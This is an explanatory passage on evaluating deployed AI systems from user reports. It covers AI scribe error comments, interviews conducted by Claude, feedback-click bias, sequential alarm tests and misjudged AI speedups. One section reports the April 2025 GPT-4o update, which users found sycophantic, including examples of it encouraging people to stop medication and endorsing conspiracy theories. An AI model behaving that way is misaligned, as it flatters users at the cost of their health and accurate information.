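The results were mixed. When the model Vicuna-7B was trained on the WildChat data, using the complaints raised its score on MT-bench, which has fairly short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, using them lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it had scored before any training. For the other model, Mistral-7B, using the complaints cut the WildBench score from 51.7 to 31.8.

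One likely reason is that a complaint often adds a new requirement. Someone who says "make it shorter" may not have mentioned length before, and a short answer can be a worse response to the original request. An automatic judge given only the original LMSYS prompts preferred the complaint-based answers to the fresh ones 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaints. Liu and colleagues also suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

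The experiment shows that using the complaints did not reliably raise benchmark scores. Because a language model also graded both benchmarks, the experiment doesn't show whether the people who complained would have preferred the new answers.

### Surveys of people who have used a system for months

A survey can ask about a whole period of use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 428 free-text survey responses from 279 physicians at a large US hospital system. The physicians used AI scribes, note-writing systems like the one in the earlier example.

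Some physicians said the AI scribe reduced typing mistakes and let them concentrate on the patient, and that its notes needed little editing. Others described invented diagnoses and examination findings, wrong immunisation records, and confusion about who was speaking when several people attended. Some said the notes needed so much editing that it added to their workload.

These accounts could all be true, since the physicians saw different patients and used products from several companies. The survey let physicians report satisfaction, which a complaint form would not. But a remark such as "it needs little editing" summarises many visits from memory, and nobody can check it against a particular note.

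### Interviews with 80,000 people

An interviewer can ask what someone meant by an answer, but interviewing takes time, so most interview studies include few people. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a way to include more people by having Claude conduct the interviews. Researchers set the goals, Claude drafts questions, and the researchers revise them. Claude then talks to each person for 10 to 15 minutes and chooses follow-up questions based on their answers. Afterwards, it helps the researchers find themes and quotations in the transcripts.

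Anthropic first tried this on 1,250 professionals: a general group of 1,000 from a wide range of jobs, 125 creative workers and 125 scientists. It recruited them through crowdwork sites, which pay people to do small online tasks, though all of them had another main job. In an accompanying survey, 86% of the general group said AI saved them time.

In the interviews, 65% of participants said that AI mainly helped them with tasks, and 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic's separate analysis of Claude conversations found that Claude helped with 47% of tasks and did 49% for the user. Participants may have described their use inaccurately, but the gap could have other causes. The two studies covered different people, and the interview figures are shares of people while the conversation figures are shares of tasks. Some participants may also have reworked Claude's output after leaving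 the chat.

The larger study ran for a week in December 2025. Anthropic used a pop-up to invite Claude users whose accounts were at least two weeks old, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports the results. Claude asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and what kind of AI development would go against their values. 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted.

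Much of what people said was about the future, so Anthropic separated experiences from expectations. Only the experiences can count as reports of what happened. For unreliable answers, 29% of respondents had seen the problem firsthand and another 8% only expected it. For AI taking away people's work or income, 4% had seen it and 14% expected it.

Users' first-hand reports could include things they saw happen to other people. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to say they had witnessed people, presumably their students, losing the habit of thinking for themselves. These educators were reporting on behalf of affected people who were not in the interview.

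The 81% can't be attributed to Claude alone, because people were talking about AI in general and Anthropic removed the names of other companies' products. The participants had also already found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and the interview began with their hopes. Anthropic acknowledges both problems but argues that the order of the questions cannot explain everything, because the tendency to mention both a benefit and its matching harm varied widely between topics, from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce. That is a fair response about question order, but it doesn't address who took part. In a separate Anthropic study of Americans in general, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI.

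Claude also sorted the transcripts into categories, and how a category was defined could change the result considerably. Claude found that 27% of answers to the question about concerns mentioned unreliability, but when it searched whole interviews for ways unreliability got in the way of good decisions, the figure was 37%.

In a different study, Anthropic found that Claude's labels for chats matched those of human raters 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the category. If the interview labels were about that accurate, a category with 27% of respondents would probably be meaningful, but one with 2%, such as worries about geopolitics, could consist mostly of mistakes.

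Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, object to calling this qualitative research at all. In their view, Claude can collect qualitative data but cannot do the work of understanding what people mean. They make three arguments:

- *Flexibility.* A human interviewer notices tone and manner and can depart from the plan, whereas Claude acts within its designers' instructions.
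- *Positionality.* Interviewers' backgrounds affect what people tell them. Someone who grew up poor may talk about debt more freely with an interviewer who did too. Claude has no background to share, and this doesn't make it neutral, because its training data can contain common stereotypes.
- *Reflexivity.* A good researcher considers how her own assumptions shaped an interview and tells readers about them. Claude cannot do this.

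The argument about flexibility seems the weakest, at least for text, because Claude's follow-up questions did change what people talked about. Many began with productivity, then spoke about time with their families once Claude asked what greater productivity would make possible. But that example strengthens the argument about reflexivity, because it is unclear whether the question uncovered a wish people already had or invited them to come up with a nobler one.

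Human interviewers would have needed between 13,000 and 20,000 hours to conduct all 80,508 interviews, at 10 to 15 minutes each, and would have had to work in 70 languages. A human team would instead have spoken to far fewer people and probably understood them better. Claude's larger set of interviews is more useful for finding out which problems people have had, but a human team's interviews would be more useful for finding out what those problems meant to them.

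### Attaching the report to the conversation

MonitrLLM, a browser extension built by Ojewale and colleagues, gives the evaluator the AI output that a user is describing, which surveys and interviews normally don't. Communities can adapt it to their own questions. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user fills in a form describing the conversation, its purpose and how it went, rates it from 1 to 5, and pastes in a link that the system uses to retrieve the full conversation. Users can later delete anything they have submitted.

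In a two-week trial, 26 students at a US university sent in 206 reports on their conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers could analyse 194 of them. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, but in 45 of these conversations (23%), the student's rating or comments indicated that they had not achieved what they wanted. ChatGPT had misunderstood the request in 15 of the 45, repeated attempts had failed in 10, and the student had noticed a factual error in 7.

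One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4, and wrote that about 10% of what ChatGPT said was inaccurate. Without that comment, the rating would suggest success, and a reader who couldn't spot the errors would think the conversation had gone well.

Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single prompt. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation may indicate difficulty more than interest. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since programming requests had both many follow-ups and many failures. A follow-up message also doesn't reliably show that the user is dissatisfied, because 70% of the conversations with follow-ups did not fail.

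The 23% is not ChatGPT's failure rate for students, because the researchers asked participants to report conversations that seemed worth reflecting on, good or bad, and students couldn't report errors they didn't notice. The researchers also used a low rating as one of the signs of failure, so the gap in ratings between successful conversations (4.54) and failed ones (3.02) is less informative than it looks.

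### Standing report systems

MonitrLLM's trial ended after two weeks, but an AI system can develop a new fault at any time. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people submit reports for as long as the system is in use. The proposed framework has six parts.

The *evaluated system* is one particular product, such as the scribe a hospital uses. General incident databases don't qualify as reports on an evaluated system, because they mostly collect news events involving any AI system. Researchers can use them to count kinds of incident, but not to describe in detail how one product behaves.

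The *affected population* is everyone whose reports the arrangement is meant to collect. For a chatbot, it could be just the users, or it could include their friends and families. For an AI medical scribe, it could be just the doctors, or it could include their patients.

The *administrator* collects and analyses the reports. A developer in this role knows when it changed the software and can fix faults directly, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body, such as a charity or regulator, sees little beyond the reports and cannot change the product, though it can apply public or legal pressure. A hospital that buys an AI scribe is in between, since it can complain to the vendor and change how its staff use the product.

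A *report* describes a specific experience. It can concern one answer, or something that built up over time, such as a chatbot telling someone's partner for two weeks that he is a "chosen one". *Aggregation* means analysing the reports together as they arrive. The *condition for action* is a pattern in the reports that leads the administrator to act. It has to be a pattern because one bad experience doesn't necessarily mean the system has a general fault.

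Dai, Raji and colleagues illustrate the framework with several cases, including the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies, the CDC and the FDA, already run.

| Part | Vaccines (VAERS) | Bank loans (hypothetical) | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated system | An approved vaccine | One bank's loan algorithm | The scribe that a hospital uses |
| Affected population | Everyone who received the vaccine | Everyone who applied to the bank for a loan | Healthcare workers who use the scribe |
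| Administrator | The CDC and FDA | A nonprofit organisation | The hospital system |
| Report | The vaccine, what happened, and personal details such as age | A claim of discrimination and personal details | A written comment, the draft note and the edits |
| Aggregation | Compare the frequency of each reported event with its usual frequency | Test whether one group suffers more harm than others | Group similar comments together |
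| Condition for action | An event is unusually frequent | One group suffers disproportionate harm | A type of error could affect patients' care |
| Action | Investigate and notify the public | Gather evidence for a legal case | Inform the company and advise the doctors |

A rejected loan applicant can't tell from her own rejection whether the algorithm treats people like her unfairly. A hundred reports combined might show it, if the administrator can account for some groups being more willing to report than others.

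The administrator also needs a statistical test designed for repeated use. If an analyst reruns an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate every time new reports arrive, each run is another chance for a false alarm, so the overall risk rises well above 5%. The proposed method for loans uses a sequential test, which keeps that risk below a chosen limit however often the analyst checks.

Breaking reports down by group can help identify who is most at risk. Doctors first noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the increased risk was mainly in younger men. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that analysing the reports by age and sex from the start could have revealed this sooner.

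Collecting reports is less useful if nobody aggregates them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the company concerned, which must respond. A customer may therefore get an answer while a problem that affects thousands goes unnoticed. Academic researchers have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, so the data could be used for more than the bureau's procedure was designed for.

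As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They accept that organised groups could flood such a system with false reports, that people may not know it exists, and that a developer may be free to ignore its findings.

### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

The scribe column in the table describes the hospital system whose survey responses appeared above. Dai, Huang and colleagues also analysed the comments about individual notes that its doctors typed into one scribe, made by Abridge. The data covered 50,123 visits with 470 physicians between June 2024 and October 2025.

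Doctors left written comments on 467 visits (0.93%). The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings, removed 77 that were unrelated to patient safety, and grouped the remaining 390 again. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication: misspelled drug names, wrong doses and inadequate instructions, for example on how to reduce a dose gradually. Another 59 concerned discussions that the scribe had left out or recorded poorly, such as those about the risks and benefits of surgery, and 37 involved confusion about who had said what or who was present.

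About a quarter of the 390 comments were about wording or formatting. The label "safety-related" is too broad for some of these, although a misspelled patient name can matter.

The comments show that these errors happened in real visits and that doctors thought them worth reporting, but not how often they happened. Seventy-two comments in 50,123 visits is about one in 700, but a doctor can correct a wrong dose without telling anyone, so the true rate could be much higher. The 18.5% also doesn't establish medication's share of the scribe's errors, since doctors may be more likely to report a wrong dose than a missing symptom.

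A few people also wrote most of the comments. Only 55 of the 470 physicians left any, and one of them left 151, almost a third of the total. The second-largest group of comments, 67 in all, was about sleep medicine and appears to reflect one specialist who commented often. The size of that group therefore doesn't show that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. But the specialist identified real omissions, such as missing symptoms, that a general evaluation might not have checked for.

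A comment doesn't always mean the software malfunctioned, either. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team behind another scribe, Hyperscribe, linked each of 107 comments to a record of the investigation into it. Some investigations led to a correction in the software. In others, the scribe had worked as designed, but the doctor had expected something else, such as for it to fill in a field automatically.

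Both scribe systems collected comments only from clinicians. The patient in the earlier example, who found the wrong tablet in her record, would have had nowhere to report it.

### What a comparison of two answers cannot show

Users can report problems that nobody told them to look for, whereas raters who compare two answers can judge only responses to the requests an evaluator gives them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained online that it had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with them too readily. Some posted examples of it encouraging people to stop taking their medication or endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Raters could have judged answers about medication if someone had included them, but OpenAI had not recognised the problem before the release.

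That fault was easy to notice and share because it affected many kinds of users and the examples were often funny or shocking. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that without a formal reporting system, a fault could go unnoticed if it affects a small group and people are unlikely to share examples of it.

Some harms also develop too slowly to appear in a single answer. Around the same time, people on Reddit described "spiritual delusions" that seemed to have come from long exchanges with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. A rater who saw one reply from such an exchange might find nothing wrong, while a partner who had watched the user change could describe the whole sequence.

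Other consequences never appear in the chat. One South Korean user told Anthropic's interviewer that, while a friendship was strained, they had talked to Claude instead of the friend because Claude seemed to understand, and had lost the friend. Raters might have judged all of Claude's replies kind and helpful.

People's accounts can also reveal that they have started using a system for something new. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe an analysis of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, in which discussion of therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The posts cannot show how common such use was, or whether the new model caused the increase. But an evaluator following the forum could have seen, almost as it happened, that test questions written for office work no longer covered what people were asking.

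## What can be concluded when most people never report?

Few people use the feedback buttons in AI products. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines a random sample of 372 Google developers who had made more than ten requests to an internal chat tool for writing code. Over nine weeks, these developers sent the tool about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 answers (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Since 120 conversations can involve at most 120 people, at least two thirds of the sample never clicked either button.

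Evaluators who recruit people and ask them to report can get reports on a much larger share of uses. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, had 11 experienced professionals use ClinGeX, an AI system that helps interpret genetic findings, in their routine work for a month. The researchers asked for a form after each analysis, whether or not the system had helped. The 96 forms covered at least 86.5% of the analyses, based on the number of conversations on the platform.

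High coverage limits how wrong the result can be. The professionals said they fully adopted ClinGeX's conclusion in 70 of the 96 analyses (73%). At 86.5% coverage, about 15 more analyses have no form. If the professionals rejected the conclusion in all 15, the figure for all analyses is 63%, and if they adopted it in all 15, it is 77%. For Google's tool, the same calculation gives a range too wide to be useful. If 60% of the conversations with a click had gone well, the figure for all conversations could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

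To narrow that range, an evaluator has to assume something about the people who stayed silent, or go and ask some of them.

### How 47% approval can mean 90%

Suppose that 1,000 people each have one conversation with a chatbot, and 900 of them are satisfied. Satisfied users click a feedback button 1% of the time, which produces 9 thumbs-up. Dissatisfied users click 10% of the time, which produces 10 thumbs-down. Only 47% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of users were satisfied. At the same rates, a million conversations would produce 9,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, which is still 47% positive.

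The size of the error depends on one ratio, which is how likely dissatisfied users are to click compared with satisfied ones:

true odds of a good conversation = (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) × that ratio

Here the clicks give odds of 9 to 10. Multiplying by the ratio of 10 gives odds of 9 to 1, which is 90%. But the evaluator sees only the 19 clicks, and other ratios fit them equally well.

| Dissatisfied users' chance of clicking, relative to satisfied users' | Share of conversations that went well |
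|---|---|
| One third | 23% |
| The same | 47% |
| 2.5 times | 69% |
| 5 times | 82% |
| 10 times | 90% |

The people who click may be mostly satisfied. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, 75.7% of sampled thumbs ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. The October figure would correspond to 61% overall satisfaction if satisfied users were twice as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, and to 86% if they were half as likely.

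*Who's in Charge?* warns against comparing such percentages with general traffic, because the people who click are self-selected, but it treats changes in the ratings over time as informative. That is reasonable only if people's clicking habits stay the same. If dissatisfied users had become 13% more likely to click, relative to satisfied ones, the positive share would have fallen from 75.7% to 73.4% with no change in the answers.

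Reading what people type produces more evidence than counting thumbs ratings, though it has its own bias. Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of developers' follow-up messages. The model labelled about 8% of all messages positive or negative, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. Its labels matched the researchers' own for 75% of a hand-labelled sample. But negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Developers have to say what is wrong with an answer to get a better one, but they can go back to work without commenting on an answer that satisfies them.

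### Modelling who responds

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to estimate the true share of good answers from users' feedback clicks. If people asking about code click more often than people asking for poems, code counts too heavily in the raw average. Their method therefore sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all conversations, including those without a click. For topics with few clicks, a hierarchical model pulls the estimate towards the average of the other topics, so that two or three angry users don't determine it.

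Sorting by topic doesn't help if dissatisfied people click more than satisfied ones within the same topic, as in the invented example. The number of clicks and the number of positive clicks in each topic aren't enough to determine three unknowns: the share of good answers, the click rate of satisfied users and the click rate of dissatisfied users.

A Bayesian analysis can add the missing information as a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, made before looking at the data. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click, with fairly wide margins around both figures. They made no such assumption about quality.

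They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored four answers to each prompt. They counted answers scoring 7 out of 10 or higher as good, which was 62.5% of them. Then they simulated users with a program that gave each topic its own click rate, made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones, and hid the scores of answers that received no click. Finally, they used each method to estimate the share of good answers from the simulated clicks.

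| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average of the clicks | 26.2% | none given |
| Weighting by topic only | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Different click rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, the same in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Click rates that vary by topic, with weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Click rates that vary by topic, with the informative priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

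Only the last interval contains the truth, and it is 34 points wide. In 50 repeats with new simulated users, this method's intervals contained the truth every time, and those from weighting by topic never did. The two models predicted the clicks about equally well, so an evaluator with real data could not have used that check to decide which interval to believe.

The success depended on knowing how people respond. In the simulation, satisfied users' click rates ranged from 2% to 12% across topics and averaged 7%, which was also the centre of the prior. Dissatisfied users typically clicked about 3.2 times as often as satisfied users, close to the assumed 2.5. When Morandi and Viswanathan made the two groups equally likely to click, the informative priors corrected for a bias that no longer existed. The estimate using those priors was off by 12.5 points, while the raw average was off by only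 2.5.

The simulated users also rated 16.7% of answers, well above the 0.5% to 5% that the paper gives for real products, and they never pressed the wrong button. The analysis left out about 49% of the conversations because they didn't fit any topic.

It is unclear where a company would get good priors. A dashboard shows how many thumbs users clicked, but not how many satisfied users stayed silent. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of all conversations go well and calculating the click rates from that. For the invented chatbot, the rates are 1.8% for satisfied users and 2% for dissatisfied ones. Putting them back into the formula gives a quality of 50%, as it would whatever the dashboard showed.

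They argue that the procedure isn't circular because the priors allow for a true quality anywhere from 30% to 70%. Priors that wide do make the interval reflect the uncertainty better. But the centre of the estimate still comes from the assumption, and the invented chatbot's quality, 90%, is outside that range. They also cite a real product whose quality was estimated at 34% from feedback, when the "true" figure was 83%. That case comes from an earlier publication by Morandi and another colleague, and the 83% was also an estimate, obtained by correction.

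A small random sample of conversations is a better source than user reports. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the model against conversations whose quality people have judged. If an evaluator draws 200 conversations at random and finds that 180 went well, the estimate is 90%, give or take about 4 points, regardless of which users report. The judges may still miss things that only the user knows. Asking users would help, but some won't answer.

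### Does one group suffer more than others?

Sometimes the overall failure rate matters less than whether a particular group fares worse. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) shows how an evaluator can investigate this using only the reports and each group's share of everyone who could have reported.

In the medical-notes example, suppose 10,000 patients can report errors in their notes, and 2,000 of them (20%) speak to the doctor through an interpreter. The hospital receives 100 reports, 35 of them from patients with interpreters. This group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the patients. That could mean the system makes more mistakes in their notes, or these patients are more willing to report.

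To separate the two, Dai, Gradu and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, written ρ, as the probability of a report divided by the probability of harm:

ρ = P(report) / P(harm)

If 500 patients have an error in their notes and the hospital receives 100 reports, ρ is 0.2, or one report for every five errors. Mistaken reports count too. Each group G has its own ratio, ρ_G, calculated the same way from its members.

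A group's over-representation is its share of the reports divided by its share of the population. By Bayes' rule, this equals its members' reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. In the example, 35 reports from 2,000 patients is 1.75%, and 100 from 10,000 is 1%. Since the probability of a report is ρ times the probability of harm, both for the group and overall, it follows that

over-representation = P(report | G) / P(report) = (ρ_G / ρ) × (P(harm | G) / P(harm))

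The last fraction is the relative risk, which is how often the group suffers harm compared with the average. Dividing both sides by ρ_G / ρ gives

relative risk = over-representation / (ρ_G / ρ)

The hospital doesn't know ρ_G / ρ, but it may be willing to assume an upper limit. If patients with interpreters submit at most 1.25 times as many reports per error as the average patient, their relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. The hospital can calculate this minimum without knowing the actual error rates. In the example, the average is 0.2 reports per error, so this group submits at most 0.25, and its 35 reports imply at least 140 errors among 2,000 patients, or 7%, compared with 5% overall.

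The conclusion depends on the limit being correct. If patients with interpreters were twice as likely to report an error, perhaps because the interpreters offered to help with the form, the relative risk would be 1.75 / 2, or about 0.88. The group that filed the 35 reports would then have a lower risk of error than average.

### Checking after every report

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried two kinds of sequential test, which allow repeated checks as reports arrive. One counts each group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a margin that accounts for chance and for all the earlier checks.

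The other works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary £1 and, before each report arrives, stakes some of it on the report coming from the group. The odds are set so that the analyst breaks even on average if the group's true share of reports is 35%, which is 1.75 times its 20% share of patients, and loses money on average if the true share is lower. With one possible stake, the money grows by 32.5% when a report comes from the group and shrinks by 17.5% when it doesn't.

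If every bet is fair or unfavourable, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. So if the analyst raises an alarm only on reaching £20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%. The analyst may change the stake after every report, as long as each stake depends only on earlier reports.

Testing several groups at once requires more evidence for each. With 29 groups and an overall false-alarm risk of 10%, the money has to reach £290.

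### Myocarditis reports from 2021

Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran these tests on past reports from VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system. VAERS combines voluntary reports from patients with reports that manufacturers and health professionals have to submit. The researchers selected reports about COVID-19 vaccines that mentioned myocarditis and took them in order of arrival. For each of 29 groups defined by age and sex, they compared the group's share of these reports with its estimated share of vaccinated people.

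With an over-representation threshold of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. With a stricter threshold of 3, it flagged them on 5 April, after 80 reports. With the threshold of 2, it also flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. The later studies that found the same pattern used more data, so the test might have saved time.

The analysis benefited from hindsight, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that the individual cases doctors described in early 2021 would have led an administrator to look for it too, which is plausible. They also had to estimate some of the population shares, because the government data gave vaccination by age and by sex but not by both together. They multiplied the two shares, which assumes that the split between men and women among vaccinated people was the same at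 every age.

Such an alarm doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness. If young men get myocarditis more often than other people anyway, they would be over-represented among the reports even if the vaccine were harmless. So vaccine monitors usually compare the number of reports with the number of cases they would expect without the vaccine. An administrator would want both this comparison and the one that raised the alarm, because they are useful for different questions.

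### Mortgage refusals with simulated reports

Mortgages are a harder case because many people complain about justified refusals. Dai, Gradu and colleagues used 2019 data on loan applications to three large US lenders. The data came from a set in which journalists had already found racial disparities. They defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had collected reports about these refusals, so the researchers simulated three reporting patterns and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

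The table gives the betting test's results with an over-representation threshold of 1.4, averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports.

| Who reports | Highest ρ_G / ρ for any group | Reports before the first alarm | True relative risk of the first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 |
| Everyone who was refused | 2.3 | 1,073 | 1.72 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 2.7 | 718 | 1.68 |

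In every pattern, at least one group over-reported by more than the 1.25 assumed in the worked example. With the limits in the table, the formula guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, so a flagged group could have fared no worse than average. The groups that the test flagged did have much higher risks, but the researchers could confirm this only because they had the full lending records.

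The last row also shows that a quick alarm doesn't necessarily mean severe harm. When more of the reports came from people whose refusals were easier to justify, the alarm sounded sooner, even though the group it identified was slightly less badly affected.

A faster but less rigorous version of the counting test failed in one case, when the threshold was 1.6 and reports came mostly from people with poor finances. It stopped after 271 reports on average, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else. This may be partly a quirk of the data, since the same test flagged groups with relative risks of 1.47 and 1.58 at the neighbouring thresholds. In the same situation, the betting test took 1,688 reports and flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.71.

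The definition of harm also prevents the relative risk from being a direct measure of discrimination. A group can have a high rate of refusals among applicants with healthy finances because more of its members have healthy finances, even if the lender treats everyone alike.

These simulated applicants were far more willing to report than users of Google's chat tool were to click. If every refused applicant reports, 1,073 refusals are enough for 1,073 reports. If only 1% reported, the administrator would have to wait for about 107,000 refusals to get as many. Low reporting doesn't bias the comparison if the rate is the same in every group, but the answer may come too late to be of much use to the people affected.

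### When the comparison breaks down

The method requires knowing each group's share of the reference population, meaning everyone who could have reported. A bank has a list of its applicants, but a chatbot's developer may not know its users' age or sex, and nobody has a list of the friends and relatives whom a chatbot affects indirectly. An error in a group's share can reverse the conclusion. If patients with interpreters made up 30% of the hospital's patients instead of 20%, their 35% of the reports would over-represent them by a factor of only 1.17. Dividing by 1.25 gives 0.93, which is no evidence of extra harm.

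The shares can also change while reports are coming in, for example when a new group starts using a product, and the administrator then has to update the comparison. Dai, Gradu and colleagues think the tests can fairly easily account for this if the current figures are available.

Unequal awareness is a harder problem. Suppose that patients with interpreters have twice as many errors in their notes but are half as likely to report each one, because the form is only in English. The two differences would cancel out, so these patients' share of the reports would match their share of all patients, and no alarm would sound however many reports came in. The administrator therefore can't conclude from the absence of an alarm that the system makes no more errors for one group than for another without separate evidence that people in each group know about the form and can use it.

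Coordinated false reports cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Suppose the hospital has 100 genuine reports, 20 of them from patients with interpreters. Adding 24 false reports in that group's name would raise its share from 20% to above 35%. That would not be enough to trigger an alarm, but determined people could submit enough false reports to do so. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that reports arrive independently of one another, and Morandi and Viswanathan also assume that feedback is honest.

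This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. One physician wrote almost a third of the comments on the AI scribe described in the previous section. Counting each person only once would deal with prolific reporters but not with an organised campaign.

### Whether it happens and how often

A single report can still be useful despite these problems. If a patient says that her note lists a tablet she stopped taking, and the recording confirms that she told the doctor she had stopped, the system makes this kind of mistake. It doesn't matter whether she is typical or how many other patients stayed silent. The company can start looking for the cause that day. If there is no recording, her report is still a reason to check other notes.

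Her report alone can't show how often the mistake happens. The hospital also needs to know how many notes could have contained it. Ten confirmed reports from 10,000 notes would mean a rate of at least 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could be higher because other errors may have gone unreported. The hospital can estimate the rate by checking a random sample of notes against the recordings, and reviewers can use the patients' reports to decide which mistakes to look for.

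When most people never report failures, a lack of reports is good evidence only that there haven't been a great many failures. If 1% of the people who experience a failure report it, 100 failures have a 37% chance of producing no reports. It takes about 300 failures to reach a 95% chance of at least one report.

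## How well do people judge what an AI system did for them?

Even if every doctor who uses the note-writing system answered a survey, some answers would still be unreliable, because doctors cannot observe everything the survey asks about. A doctor can report from experience that the drafts annoy her, or that she had to delete a wrongly listed tablet from one on Tuesday. But to say that the software saves her an hour a day, she has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

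The missing day is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. The effect of an AI system on a person is the difference between two outcomes:

effect = outcome with the AI system − outcome without it

The effect of an AI system is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, and users experience only the first. This applies to time saved, learning and long-term changes in wellbeing. A student may remember that a chatbot's explanation made sense, but he can't know how he would have done in the exam if he had spent the evening with a textbook instead. A woman who feels less lonely in May than in March can't easily tell whether the chatbot or the change in weather helped.

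### Less effort, but little time saved

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, compared predicted and measured completion times for 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. One group of 401 people predicted the times. The researchers randomly assigned another 836 people to do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window, and counted only answers of adequate quality.

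People's predictions of how long they would take working alone were off by only 2.5 seconds on average, but only because errors of 24 to 29 seconds on two types of task went in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. Their predictions for working with AI were almost a minute too short. They expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but times with and without it did not differ reliably overall, although AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer, apparently because they had to work through its wordy answers.

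The people with AI did find the work easier, rating their effort 0.61 points lower on a 7-point scale. Because the study assigned AI at random, this difference is good evidence that AI reduced the effort they felt. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake ease for speed. That is plausible, but the people who made the predictions hadn't done the tasks, so the study shows mistaken expectations, not mistaken memories. Experience with AI didn't seem to help, since frequent users made errors as large as those of people who rarely used it.

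*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a similar gap: people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5. They also overestimated how much effort it would save. They accurately predicted the effort of working with AI, so they must have overestimated the effort of working without it. People may be the best judges of how hard a task felt, but only after they have done it.

### Sixteen programmers who thought they were faster

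METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well people judged work they had already finished. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025.

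The coin toss supplies the missing comparison. Nobody did the same task twice, but chance makes the two sets of tasks similar on average, so AI is the likely cause of any large difference in time. The researchers calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and adjusted it for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. Over 246 tasks, the result was +19%, so the developers were slower with AI. They had predicted −24%, and after the study they still estimated −20%. In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers believed it had taken 80. Outside experts did no better: economists predicted −39% and machine-learning researchers −38%.

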